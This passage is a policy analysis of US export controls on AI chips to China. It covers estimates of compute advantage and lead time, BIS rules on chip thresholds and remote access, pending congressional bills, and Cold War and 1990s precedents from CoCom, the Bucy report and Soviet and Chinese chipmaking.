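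The months in the table are an upper estimate of what a rule would achieve soon, because they describe only one year's new chips and companies train on everything they have installed. IFP put the American advantage in AI supercomputers at about 5 to 1 in 2025, and AI Frontiers puts the current ratio of total compute at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Deliveries would have to continue at 31 to 1 for several years to bring the whole stock near that ratio.

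Smuggling alone shortens the lead by nine months, more than twice the further reduction from selling China a million H200s on top of it. Without smuggling, the same million H200s would cut the advantage from 31 to 1 to 12 to 1 and shorten the lead by about eight months, because the first chips to reach a country with very little compute have the largest effect. This strengthens the case for strict denial only if the government can enforce it, since licensing some sales shortens the lead by less when smuggled chips are already getting through. Smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and those chips made up about a third of Chinese compute.

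The choice of measure also affects the result. The TPP of Nvidia's Blackwell chips reflects their very high speed on 4-bit numbers, which developers had hardly begun to use for training when IFP wrote in December 2025. An H200 does 44 per cent of the work of a B300 on 8-bit numbers, against 26 per cent by TPP. In 8-bit arithmetic, and with the same smuggling, a million H200s would lower the advantage from about 10 to 1 to 5.4 to 1, and the loss would be five months instead of four. The difference between measures is larger for the H20. By TPP, 1.3 million H20s equal about 194,000 H200s. But IFP rated the H20 as 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running finished models, so for that purpose the order was equivalent to nearly 1.6 million H100s.

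IFP's own estimate for the H200 is much worse for the United States than the table, because it sets no limit on quantity, whereas the January rule has a cap. IFP assumed that China would spend as much as it would have spent on B30As, with up to $15 billion in state subsidies, and would get 70 per cent as much compute for the money. The American advantage would then fall from 21:1 to between 4.0:1 and 1.3:1. If American companies learned to exploit Blackwell's 4-bit speed, it would fall from 49:1 to between 6.7:1 and 2.1:1.

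CFR assessed the same decision against what China can make for itself. It assumed Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, far above public estimates, and still found that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 2 per cent in the second. If China bought three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more compute than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest in operation when CFR wrote.

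Selling chips to China may also directly delay deliveries to American buyers. If the supply of memory is fixed, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to IFP's 2026 paper. Measured in 8-bit arithmetic, the compute delayed for American customers would be 1.7 times what China gained.

Exports have so far fallen well short of these scenarios. BIS approved more than 879,000 chips, but Nvidia shipped only a small part of its share of them, and Beijing discouraged purchases. IFP had predicted that Beijing would relax once Huawei's supply ran out, because Chinese developers need more chips than Huawei can make. The estimates are best read as what could happen under a permissive rule if Beijing stops discouraging purchases.

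### Closing the gap under the line

BIS turned Sullivan's principle into rules on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two thresholds, one for processing speed and the other, 600 gigabytes a second, for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, only just met both.

Nvidia responded by slowing the connection between chips. Its A800 and H800 kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at about 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell them freely. Buyers had to wait somewhat longer for chips to pass data to each other. Chinese companies could buy the H800 for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, and DeepSeek trained its best-known models largely on H800s and H20s, according to IFP.

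In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and began requiring a licence for any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip also had at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. The H800's TPP of about 15,800 was more than three times the first threshold. BIS also set a looser tier of control, which began at a TPP of 2,400 for most large chips.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, 32 points below the threshold for the looser tier. The new test did not measure memory speed, which was the H20's strength, and by then developers were using more of their compute to run models at length. BIS stopped H20 sales in April 2025 with a letter to Nvidia, not a new threshold. Designers can see from a limit on a chip's specifications which quality to cut and which to keep, so regulators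 pursuing maximal denial have to keep finding the quality that the last limit missed.

Denying chips would achieve little if China could soon make equivalent ones, so BIS restricted chipmaking as well. The October 2022 rule also required licences to send tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and for Americans to help run those factories. IFP calculates that in 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processors, after adjusting for quality. Chinese factories also discard many more defective chips. Assuming that 12.5 per cent of Chinese chips and 60 per cent of American ones are usable, IFP puts the advantage at 170 to 180 times. Much of the chipmaking equipment comes from Dutch and Japanese companies, so these controls depend on allied governments.

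Some of the controls came too late to have their full effect. Plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, leaked almost six months before BIS acted in December 2024. Huawei used that time to stockpile about a year's supply. It also obtained more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies. BIS responded in early 2025 with stricter checks on the customers of chip factories. IFP concludes that officials need to forecast better and act faster. Speed matters more under maximal denial than under a fixed lag, because every announced tightening gives buyers a reason to buy early.

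### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and left unclear how it would treat Chinese companies' overseas operations. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department said it would require licences for chips sent to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips went, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them.

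The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on renting remote access to advanced chips and directed its release, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) statement. BIS published the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. It took effect that day, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The text uses "super intelligence" for AI throughout, as an executive order now requires.

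The licence requirement starts at 12 million TPP and applies to data centres anywhere in the world. It covers compute supplied to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. If the 25,000 chips that trained GPT-4 were A100s, that cluster had about 125 million TPP, ten times the threshold.

The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre starts renting above the threshold after it receives its chips, the owner or operator must get a licence. A data centre that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

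BIS separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American export control system. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

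The rule is broad but stops well short of maximal denial. BIS will review applications case by case, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia faces a looser standard than one that wants to buy them for its own data centre there. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so inspectors would have to check what a data centre is doing as well as what it contains.

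BIS applies its compute threshold to data centres that work together as one system, as Morrison Foerster explains. Training a frontier model needs many closely connected chips, so the rule constrains it fairly well. Running a finished model does not, so ten unconnected data centres with 700 H200s each could serve as many agents as one with 7,000 without any of them exceeding the threshold.

### Bills in Congress

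Several bills would write parts of this policy into law. The SAFE Chips Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in December 2025, comes closest to maximal denial. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licences for chips better than those China could already buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would let Congress review and block large sales of AI chips, much as it can block arms sales. His committee approved it in January 2026.

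That month the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act by a wide margin. It would give BIS explicit power over remote use of chips. Export control law covers goods, software and technology, so the November rule regulates the chips that go into a data centre instead of their rental. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rental arrangements as contestable, and a statute would give later rules a clearer legal basis. The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling by requiring a way to verify the location of exported chips. IFP had this kind of enforcement in mind when it modelled a year without smuggling.

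Moolenaar's SCALE Act combines a rolling threshold for each chip with a presumption of denial that lasts until the adversaries' share of AI hardware falls below 5 per cent. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Without a statute, the executive branch can reverse itself quickly, as it did on the H20 within three months in 2025.

### Where the policy would stop

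Critics of Sullivan's formula can fairly object that it has no stopping point. A fixed lag specifies how far behind China should be, whereas a lead "as large as possible" implies that a government two years ahead should try for three. This is a problem for safety work because a developer that needs a year to test and repair a model has no use for an unlimited lead, while the drawbacks of the policy continue.

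Under BIS regulations quoted by IFP, a control is no longer justified once the Commerce Secretary finds that a buyer can get a comparable product from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Huawei's 910C did not meet that standard in 2025 because too few were available. CFR expects Huawei to have no chip better than the H200 until late 2027, and not to supply one widely until 2028. Denying chips at the H200's level could then lose its purpose, even by its supporters' reasoning. At that point maximal denial would come close to the rolling threshold, except that American officials would not have to offer a better chip.

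A related complaint is that the principle cannot decide individual licence applications. Every chip sold shortens the lead a little, so a consistent official would refuse every sale, including those whose effect is too small to measure. Supporters can accept this because a presumption of denial is easy for officials to apply and for companies to predict, and officials would not need the annual estimates of Huawei's output that a compute ceiling requires.

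Officials could also estimate how much lead each sale would give up. On IFP's figures for 2026, with smuggling, selling 100,000 H200s would shorten the lead by about two weeks. The 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent would shorten it by about three weeks if all were H200s and all shipped. The loss would be smaller if measured against the whole stock of installed chips. Losing three weeks may seem acceptable in return for revenue or a trade concession, and officials who consider only one licence at a time may approve a long series of them. That risk is the best argument for a blanket rule, though a cap on total compute would also prevent it and still allow some trade.

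The list of controlled items has also tended to grow. Since 2022 the United States has added slower chips, memory, factory customers and rented compute, a progressive expansion that Morrison Foerster describes as happening "in fits and starts". IFP wants further limits on memory speed and on an older class of lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto silicon. Sullivan's reasoning could extend the list beyond chips, since he also called biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers".

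The expansion has been narrow relative to the number of new rules, because nearly all of them close another route to large amounts of AI compute and BIS has also removed controls. In November it dropped the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing and its controls on AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the new rule brings Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries under a licence requirement because of what Chinese customers might do there. When BIS closes one route, the next tends to run through a country that has no dispute with the United States, and under maximal denial officials have no reason to leave it open.

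## How CoCom decided what the Soviet bloc could buy

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried both a broad embargo and a limit that rose as technology advanced. From 1950 to 1994, they agreed on what to withhold from communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The Soviet computer industry spent those decades trying to catch up with the West, which makes it the closest historical parallel to China's AI chipmakers.

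CoCom's members agreed to follow the rules they adopted unanimously, but no treaty bound them to do so and CoCom had no power to punish them. Its founders probably never wrote their agreement down, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress. Seven countries took part at first and 15 by 1953, including West Germany and Japan.

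### Three lists and a periodic review

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions list covered military goods, and the atomic energy list covered nuclear materials and reactors. Members rarely argued about either. The industrial list covered dual-use goods such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers, which have civilian uses but could also help an army.

The industrial list had three parts. Members agreed not to sell anything on International List I unless CoCom approved an exception. They could sell goods on List II up to a set value or number of units. List III goods had no such limit, but the exporting government had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale. The January 2026 chip rule combines the three methods in its speed limit, volume cap and customer checks.

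Members revised the lists in reviews, usually three or four years apart. For the 1979 review, governments had to submit proposals to add or delete items at least four months before it began. Any member could answer a proposal with a counterproposal, preferably 45 to 60 days before the start. Delegates then circulated a draft with the agreed changes. If every government accepted it, the new list took effect after 60 days. Otherwise, a government could seek to revise an item if a second government supported the change, and members could propose further changes to make the items consistent.

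CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so one objection could block any tightening or loosening of the controls, which favoured the existing rules. As computers improved, an unchanged speed limit became stricter relative to the best machines on the market.

In Washington, technical task groups from several departments prepared the American position on each item. They compared what the United States, its CoCom partners, neutral countries and communist countries could make. They also considered the item's civilian and military uses, the pace of technical change, and whether a buyer could find a substitute or learn to make the product by taking it apart. The comparison of manufacturing ability resembles the rolling technical threshold in the SCALE Act, but OTA describes no formula for turning that comparison into a limit. The groups tended to disband between reviews, which delayed American proposals.

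### A shorter list with newer limits

CoCom did not publish its lists. The table's figures up to 1976 are estimates that OTA took from two researchers, who used national lists and private interviews. The last two figures are from Raanan (1991), *For Whom the Bell Tolls*.

| Date | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
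| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |
| 1985 | 124 |
| June 1990 | 78 |

CoCom came closest to maximal denial during the Korean War. Its early lists even included typewriters, as Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. By July 1958 members had removed nearly 60 per cent of the items, because the fighting had ended and European governments wanted more trade with the East.

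The number of items on the list is a crude measure of strictness. The first list was shorter than the 1976 list, although OTA considered the early controls stringent. One item can cover a whole class of goods, and members could loosen it by raising a technical limit without removing it from the list. That seems to have been their usual method by the 1970s. The US administration said in 1978 that most changes consisted of "modernizing the technical descriptions to reflect technological progress".

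In the 1960s members also accepted American proposals to control integrated circuits and computers, and in return the United States agreed to drop controls on many military items that the Soviets had already acquired, according to Raanan. American officials had wanted to hold back the whole Soviet economy, but by then CoCom was trying to limit only Soviet military growth. The result was closer to a fixed lag than to maximal denial, although no rule set the size of the lag.

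### The Bucy report and the value of lead time

*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, proposed a principle for deciding which technologies to release. It is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, who chaired the task force. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors.

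The task force defined the aim of export controls as protecting American lead time over communist countries, and called that lead time "extremely perishable". A leader has to find each improvement by itself, while a follower can also use knowledge that spreads from the leader. If both are on the same path, the gap narrows regardless of the controls.

Officials could estimate how fast a gap would close from the buyer's current manufacturing practice and its speed of progress. The task force charted technological capability against experience or time. The lowest line, for a country with weak industry, little research and no outside help, rises slowly. The line for a country with research support comparable to America's is steeper. The steepest is the "teaching path" of a country that already has a reasonable industrial base and whose foreign suppliers actively train it.

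A second chart distinguishes two kinds of progress. Evolutionary advances are small improvements that come with practice and move a country along a smooth curve. A revolutionary advance is a new concept that moves the country to a higher curve, which it might not have reached through small improvements even after many years. The task force thought revolutionary advances were easier to protect, because few people understand them at first and their owners know they are valuable.

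A third chart combines the two. If a buyer is at point B and the product for sale is at C, slightly ahead on the same curve, the sale matters little because the buyer would soon have reached C alone. A product at D, much further ahead on that curve, would let the buyer skip so many small steps that the effect would resemble a revolution. Point E is on the higher curve. The task force would allow a sale at C, deny the key elements of anything at E, and weigh cases in between by comparing the buyer's immediate gain with what it would eventually achieve without the sale.

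Like supporters of the rolling technical threshold, the task force judged exports against the buyer's current technology rather than the seller's best product, but it also considered how fast the buyer was advancing. It recommended near-maximal denial for revolutionary advances and would have withheld their key elements from neutral countries too.

The task force cared more about how a technology reached the buyer than about the product itself. It ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, from "turnkey" factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, down to trade exhibits. Licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures came just below turnkey factories. Selling a product without detailed operating instructions came fourteenth. The members thought that taking products apart rarely revealed current manufacturing methods. They made an exception for "keystone" equipment,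 meaning machines that complete a production line and let the buyer use all of it.

They therefore wanted CoCom to shorten its list drastically and officials to concentrate on five questions:

- Does the product have significant military use because of what it can do?
- Does it provide a critical manufacturing capability?
- Does the sale involve active steps to transfer technology?
- Would the buyer get the technology in a form useful for design or manufacturing?
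- Is the technology changing fast?

The task force put little trust in a buyer's promise not to use a product for military purposes. A seller required to report its own customer's violations would have a conflict of interest, and know-how cannot be taken back once it has been transferred.

These recommendations suited the companies whose executives sat on the task force. The companies could sell more products while the government helped protect their manufacturing secrets. But officials from the Defense and Commerce Departments and the CIA were also members, and the four industry subcommittees reached similar conclusions independently. CoCom later shifted its emphasis from finished products to critical technology, as the task force had urged.

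### Applying the rule to one computer

The American company DEC introduced the VAX-11/780 computer in 1978. It handled data 32 bits at a time, twice as many as DEC's earlier PDP-11. Soviet factories were copying the PDP-11 and still had trouble with quality in 1979, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). Those copies had appeared three to five years after the originals. The CIA expected the first Soviet 32-bit minicomputer by the end of 1985, seven years after the VAX.

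An official in 1978 could have called the VAX evolutionary, because it was DEC's next step after the PDP-11, or revolutionary, because the Soviets had no minicomputer like it. Under the task force's rule, the official would probably have refused the sale either way, because the Soviets were so far behind.

By 1986, if the CIA's forecast was right, a VAX sale would have given Soviet engineers little that they could not build themselves. The five questions could still have led to a refusal. Selling a product is one of the weaker ways to pass on know-how, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) explained that the Soviets wanted VAXes to help design chips. That made the computer a manufacturing tool as well as a product.

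The example also shows a weakness in the curves, which track the best technology a country can put into practice but not how much of it the country can produce. If Soviet factories had built 20 machines a year, the gap on the chart would have closed while most Soviet chip designers were still waiting for a computer.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

Soviet computing was only slightly behind the West's at first. The CIA found in an earlier assessment that Soviet scientists had built electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists. Goodman writes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that the United States was the leading developer by the early 1950s, but that Soviet computing was still a serious challenge to the West in the late 1950s. By 1967 Western machines were far superior. Soviet mainframes, the large computers that ran big organisations, arrived seven to eight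 years after the IBM models they copied, in both the first generation of the early 1970s and the second at the end of the decade.

The CIA's 1985 estimates of the American lead are the most detailed. Its analysts measured the lead retrospectively, by matching an American civilian product with the Soviet product that did the same job and counting the years between their first deliveries.

| Technology | Soviet lag in 1985 | Example |
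|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years | The Soviets copied Intel's 8080A after five years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years | The Soviet SM-4 followed DEC's PDP-11/40 by five years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years | Soviet Ryad computers followed IBM's System/360 and System/370 |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years | |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years | Cray delivered its first in 1976, and the CIA expected no Soviet one before 1985 |
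| High-performance disks | About 10 years | A 200-megabyte Soviet drive came a decade after IBM's |

Comparing the dates of first deliveries understates the lag of a country that can make a few good machines but cannot mass-produce them. The CIA thought that counting quantity, quality and cost added about four years to the Soviet lag in mainframes, for a total of 11 or 12 years. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

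Other estimates were similar but broader. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West in general and up to 15 years behind in parts of computing. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) put the lag in computer hardware at four to ten years.

American officials disagreed about whether the gap was growing. In March 1985 the CIA expected that by 1986 the American lead in computers would grow by one to three years. That September the Defense Department's white paper put the Western lead in microelectronics at four to six years, down from 10 to 12 in the mid-1970s. Those figures imply that the lead was shrinking by about seven months a year.

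The two estimates cover different things, and a finished computer depends on disks and software as well as chips. But the CIA's list of copied microprocessors does not show the same narrowing. Four American designs that the Soviets copied between 1977 and 1979 had been on the market for an average of four years, and five copied between 1981 and 1983 for an average of six (CIA). Nine chips are a small sample, and the Soviets may have copied some designs late only because their engineers had other priorities. The white paper was also a public argument for tighter controls, while the CIA's assessment was secret.

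### Smuggled computers and chipmaking equipment

Clandestine operations and illegal trade supplied the "overwhelming share" of the militarily significant technology the Soviets acquired, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982).

The Office of the Secretary of Defense described two Soviet programmes for acquiring Western technology. In the first, the commission that oversaw weapons production sought documents and single machines to copy. It had about half a billion roubles a year to spend, and its requests included technical documents on IBM's System/370 and an American machine for testing memory chips. Copying the tester saved Soviet engineers several hundred person-years of work. In the second, trade officials and intelligence officers bought equipment in bulk for factories. Over about ten years the Soviets obtained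 more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of which Western export controls had not covered. Illegal purchases in one year of the early 1970s included 99 furnaces for treating silicon wafers and 30 machines for growing silicon crystals.

Richard Mueller, a West German trader, worked through more than 75 companies in several countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send seven large DEC computers and related equipment to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment. The CIA estimated that the Soviets were then about two years from building a comparable machine.

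The computers the Soviet Union obtained did not necessarily go where they were most useful. Galeev and Sastry cite Soviet archives in which a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Ministries bid against each other and created shortages for domestic users.

### CoCom or central planning

In 1985 the CIA attributed the Soviet computer lag mostly to the Soviet system. Planners could not respond quickly to design changes, so factories ran short of components. Managers chased production quotas at the expense of quality and had little reason to risk new methods. Secrecy led separate teams to repeat each other's work, and officials feared that widespread computers would weaken their control of information. The CIA did not list Western export controls among the main causes.

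The fate of a memory factory in Yerevan supports this view. A Japanese company built it for the Soviets and handed it over in December 1976, with documents detailed enough for them to build duplicates. The Bucy task force ranked turnkey factories as the most effective kind of transfer. The plant could make 180 million bits of memory in 18 months, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were of poor quality. The technology was also ageing, since the Japanese company stopped making that type of memory in 1976.

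A team needed one to four years to copy a microprocessor, according to the CIA, but anyone with one copy of a program could reproduce it at once. Export controls were therefore much less effective for software than for machines, and the Soviets were using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. But they were still five to ten years behind in building large software systems.

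The evidence that CoCom mattered is strongest for manufacturing equipment. The Defense Department argued that smuggled and purchased machines were largely responsible for Soviet progress in microelectronics. If so, a shortage of such machines had been holding the industry back. In 1985 the Soviets wanted to buy a complete factory for personal computers, and the CIA called CoCom's restrictions a "major obstacle". A shortage of foreign currency also limited how many Western computers the Soviets could buy.

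*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that Soviet policy and American export licensing reinforced each other. In 1967, within months of the United States agreeing to license production lines for low-performance computers to Eastern Europe, Soviet leaders decided to rely on foreign computer designs and cut back original work at home. Cappiello believes that the prospect of buying Western technology drew resources away from Soviet research and left the industry dependent on its rivals.

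This is the best historical support for the hope that a fixed lag would weaken a rival's own industry. But it rests partly on the timing of the two decisions, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to copy, including the cost of research and the superiority of Western machines. Engineers who copy finished products also tend to stay behind by roughly the time it takes to copy them, which would help explain why the mainframe lag was the same in both generations.

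None of these accounts quantifies how much of the lag CoCom caused. Soviet planning probably explains most of it, because the Soviets fell short even where they had the technology. CoCom made the shortage of good equipment worse and raised the price of evading the controls.

### Where the comparison with AI chips holds

The Bucy task force's emphasis on manufacturing applies well to AI chips. Controls on chipmaking tools matter more to Huawei's long-term progress than the sale of any one chip, just as furnaces and testers mattered more to Soviet factories than a few VAXes. Both the Soviet Union and China could design a respectable product sooner than they could make enough of it. Smugglers also used front companies and false customers in both periods, and Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of Chinese compute suggests that the problem is at least as serious now.

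The task force's rule can be applied to the H200 as well. The time a buyer saves is roughly how long it would take to match the product by itself:

years saved = ln(performance ratio) / ln(1 + buyer's annual improvement)

The formula gives a saving of about 18 months for the H200's 32 per cent advantage over Huawei's 910C if Chinese chips improve by 20 per cent a year, and less than six months if they improve by 80 per cent. Both figures suggest an evolutionary advance, and a task force that ranked product sales near the bottom might well have approved the chip but refused the tools to make it.

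That conclusion leaves out the main effect of the sale, which is the added compute. A Chinese developer can use an H200 as soon as it is installed, without learning how to build one. A million of them supply a million times as much compute, even if Huawei's engineers learn little from them. The task force's test of "intrinsic utility", meaning what a product enables its user to do, is a better guide here than its ranking of know-how.

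The task force also warned that Soviet programmers and technicians would learn skills on large American computers, and that the state could then redirect those skills to military work. This warning counts against the later argument that American products keep a rival dependent. Chinese AI engineers likewise gain skills by using Nvidia's chips, whatever effect the chips have on the market for Huawei's.

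AI chips are harder to track than the computers that most worried CoCom. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) considered supercomputers controllable because they were large, few in number and dependent on the supplier for maintenance. Nvidia makes AI chips by the million, and each is small enough to carry. A frontier training cluster is much easier to find than individual chips, which favours rules that apply to data centres.

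China is also a far stronger opponent than the Soviet Union was. Galeev and Sastry point out that China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, that its technology companies sell abroad, and that it has recruited engineers from leading foreign chip companies. The Soviet Union had few such advantages. CoCom's members also at least agreed on their controls in advance.

The largest difference between CoCom and AI chip controls may be speed. CoCom reviewed its controls every three or four years, which was tolerable when the Soviets were five or more years behind. A tenfold American advantage in compute is a lead of only about 20 months, so at CoCom's pace an error in one review could last longer than the lead the controls were meant to protect.

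## What happened when the limit moved with the technology, 1986–2008

CoCom's members negotiated increases in their limits, but nobody set how far behind the Soviet bloc should stay. In the 1990s American officials came closer to maintaining a fixed lag for China, first in chipmaking equipment and then, more openly, in fast computers. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined both sets of controls while they were in force.

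### An unwritten lag of two generations

Officials used export licences to keep China's chip factories at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the world's best commercial production, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The undersecretary of commerce for export administration and a Pentagon official in charge of technology security told GAO this in March 2001. The regulations did not specify this gap. They allowed most exports to China and reserved long reviews or refusals for goods that would directly and significantly help China's armed forces in fields such as air superiority and antisubmarine warfare.

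Engineers count generations by feature size, the width of the smallest parts on a chip, which they then measured in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Each generation shrinks the features by about 28 per cent, so:

generations behind = ln(China's feature size / US feature size) / ln(1 / 0.72)

The table applies this to GAO's figures. GAO estimated the lag in years for 1986 and 2008. The other lags are based on when American companies had been at China's level.

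| Year | China (microns) | US (microns) | Generations behind | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 | 7–10 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 | More than 8 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 | About 9 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 4–5 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 2–3 |
| 2008 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 1.1 | 1–2 |

GAO put the gap in 2001 at two years or less, slightly below the table's figure. By GAO's estimates, the gap shrank by five to eight years over 15 years, an average erosion rate of four to six months a year. Measured in generations, the gap widened until the mid-1990s, and nearly all the narrowing came afterwards. Between 1997 and 2001–02, China's lag fell from about nine years to two or three, an erosion rate of 14 to 21 months a year.

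In these years Chinese factories made as much progress in 12 months as American ones had made in more than two years, so the American lead shrank by more than 12 months a year. At that pace, a 20-month lead would be gone in less than a year and a half. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, partly because a follower that is far behind can skip steps that a close follower cannot. Even so, the two-generation lag held only in 1999, when the shrinking gap briefly equaled two generations.

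The Defense Department disputed the last step. It cited a November 2001 press release from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced chipmaker, as evidence that the company was working at 0.25 microns, not 0.18. That figure put China 2.0 generations behind, a lag the department said it had no policy of maintaining. GAO replied that SMIC's own managers had confirmed its 0.18-micron figure, which put the gap at one generation. An expert at the Naval Research Laboratory thought the world's best commercial production in 2001 was still at 0.18 microns, which would reduce that gap to zero.

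### How the gap closed under the controls

Five of China's eight newest chip factories were joint ventures with foreign companies such as NEC and Philips, and foreign investors wholly owned or funded the other three. The Bucy report had ranked such arrangements, which involve active teaching, among the most effective ways to transfer technology.

Export licensing did little to slow the flow of chipmaking equipment and materials to China. From 1997 to 2000 the US government reviewed nearly $1.6 billion of licence applications for these exports and refused about half of one per cent by value. The official control list still began at 0.50 microns, about four generations behind the frontier by 2001, while American, European and Japanese authorities were licensing equipment at least two generations better. The other supplier countries belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, which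 did not oblige them to refuse any exports.

Approved licences usually came with conditions, such as a minimum feature size or a ban on certain products, but American officials in China had not checked any chipmaking equipment for compliance in five years. This was partly because the Chinese government controlled the schedule of inspections. Engineers could also tune equipment designed for 0.25–0.18 microns to work at 0.18–0.13, although more of the chips then failed. This could shorten a lag based on the specifications of exported machines by up to a generation.

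The Commerce, Defense and State Departments all told GAO that no two-generation policy existed. Commerce weakened that denial in its detailed comments, where it acknowledged that "certain exports" were limited to two generations behind the state of the art. It added that officials had approved better equipment for factories that American companies owned outright.

The State Department had a stronger reply. Without controls, it argued, China would have obtained better equipment sooner and with fewer restrictions on its use. That is plausible, but GAO declined to speculate about it. The government lacked the studies that might have settled the matter. Since 1987, Commerce had not completed an assessment of foreign availability, meaning whether China could buy equivalent equipment elsewhere. Equipment makers had not asked for a new one because the last had taken several years and was out of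 date when it appeared. A Pentagon directive called for a yearly assessment of the total effect of technology transfers on American security, but neither Defense nor Commerce had made one for chipmaking.

The State Department also pointed out that GAO had not identified any licensed export that made a significant contribution to China's military. GAO agreed that no single machine would do so, but said it was concerned about the cumulative effect. Officials now face the same difficulty with AI chips, where each licence shortens the lead by a few weeks.

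It is less clear that the lag in commercial chipmaking mattered to the armed forces. The processor in the new F-22 fighter had 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what Chinese factories could make in 2002, so the commercial lag did not carry over to the parts that weapons used.

### The gap in 2008

Six years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found the gap almost unchanged. SMIC could make chips at 65 nanometres (0.065 microns) and American companies at 45, which put the Americans about one generation, or one to two years, ahead. The erosion rate since 2002 had fallen to nearly zero. If the Defense Department was right that China was two generations, or three to four years, behind in 2002, the rate had fallen only to about four months a year.

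China's dependence on foreign equipment is a more likely reason for this than the controls. Chinese factories still bought about 97 per cent of their equipment, by value, from abroad, and China had no domestic maker of advanced lithography machines. A factory that depends on its suppliers' newest tools can get close to the frontier but has trouble passing it. Even under the controls, the Commerce Department introduced a programme in June 2007 that let approved Chinese companies receive some controlled equipment without individual licences, and IBM licensed its 45-nanometre process to SMIC that December.

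China's best factory was also unrepresentative of its industry. In 2006 about 82 per cent of the country's production capacity was four to seven generations old, and about 7 per cent was within a generation of the frontier. The best Soviet computers had likewise been well ahead of most Soviet output.

### A limit between two bounds

The second case involved a published limit. From 1991 the United States and Japan, then the main producers of supercomputers, agreed to apply special safeguards to any machine above 195 MTOPS. MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, measures peak speed on paper, as TPP does today. By early 1993 ordinary engineering workstations were passing the limit, and an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton about the limit when he visited the company.

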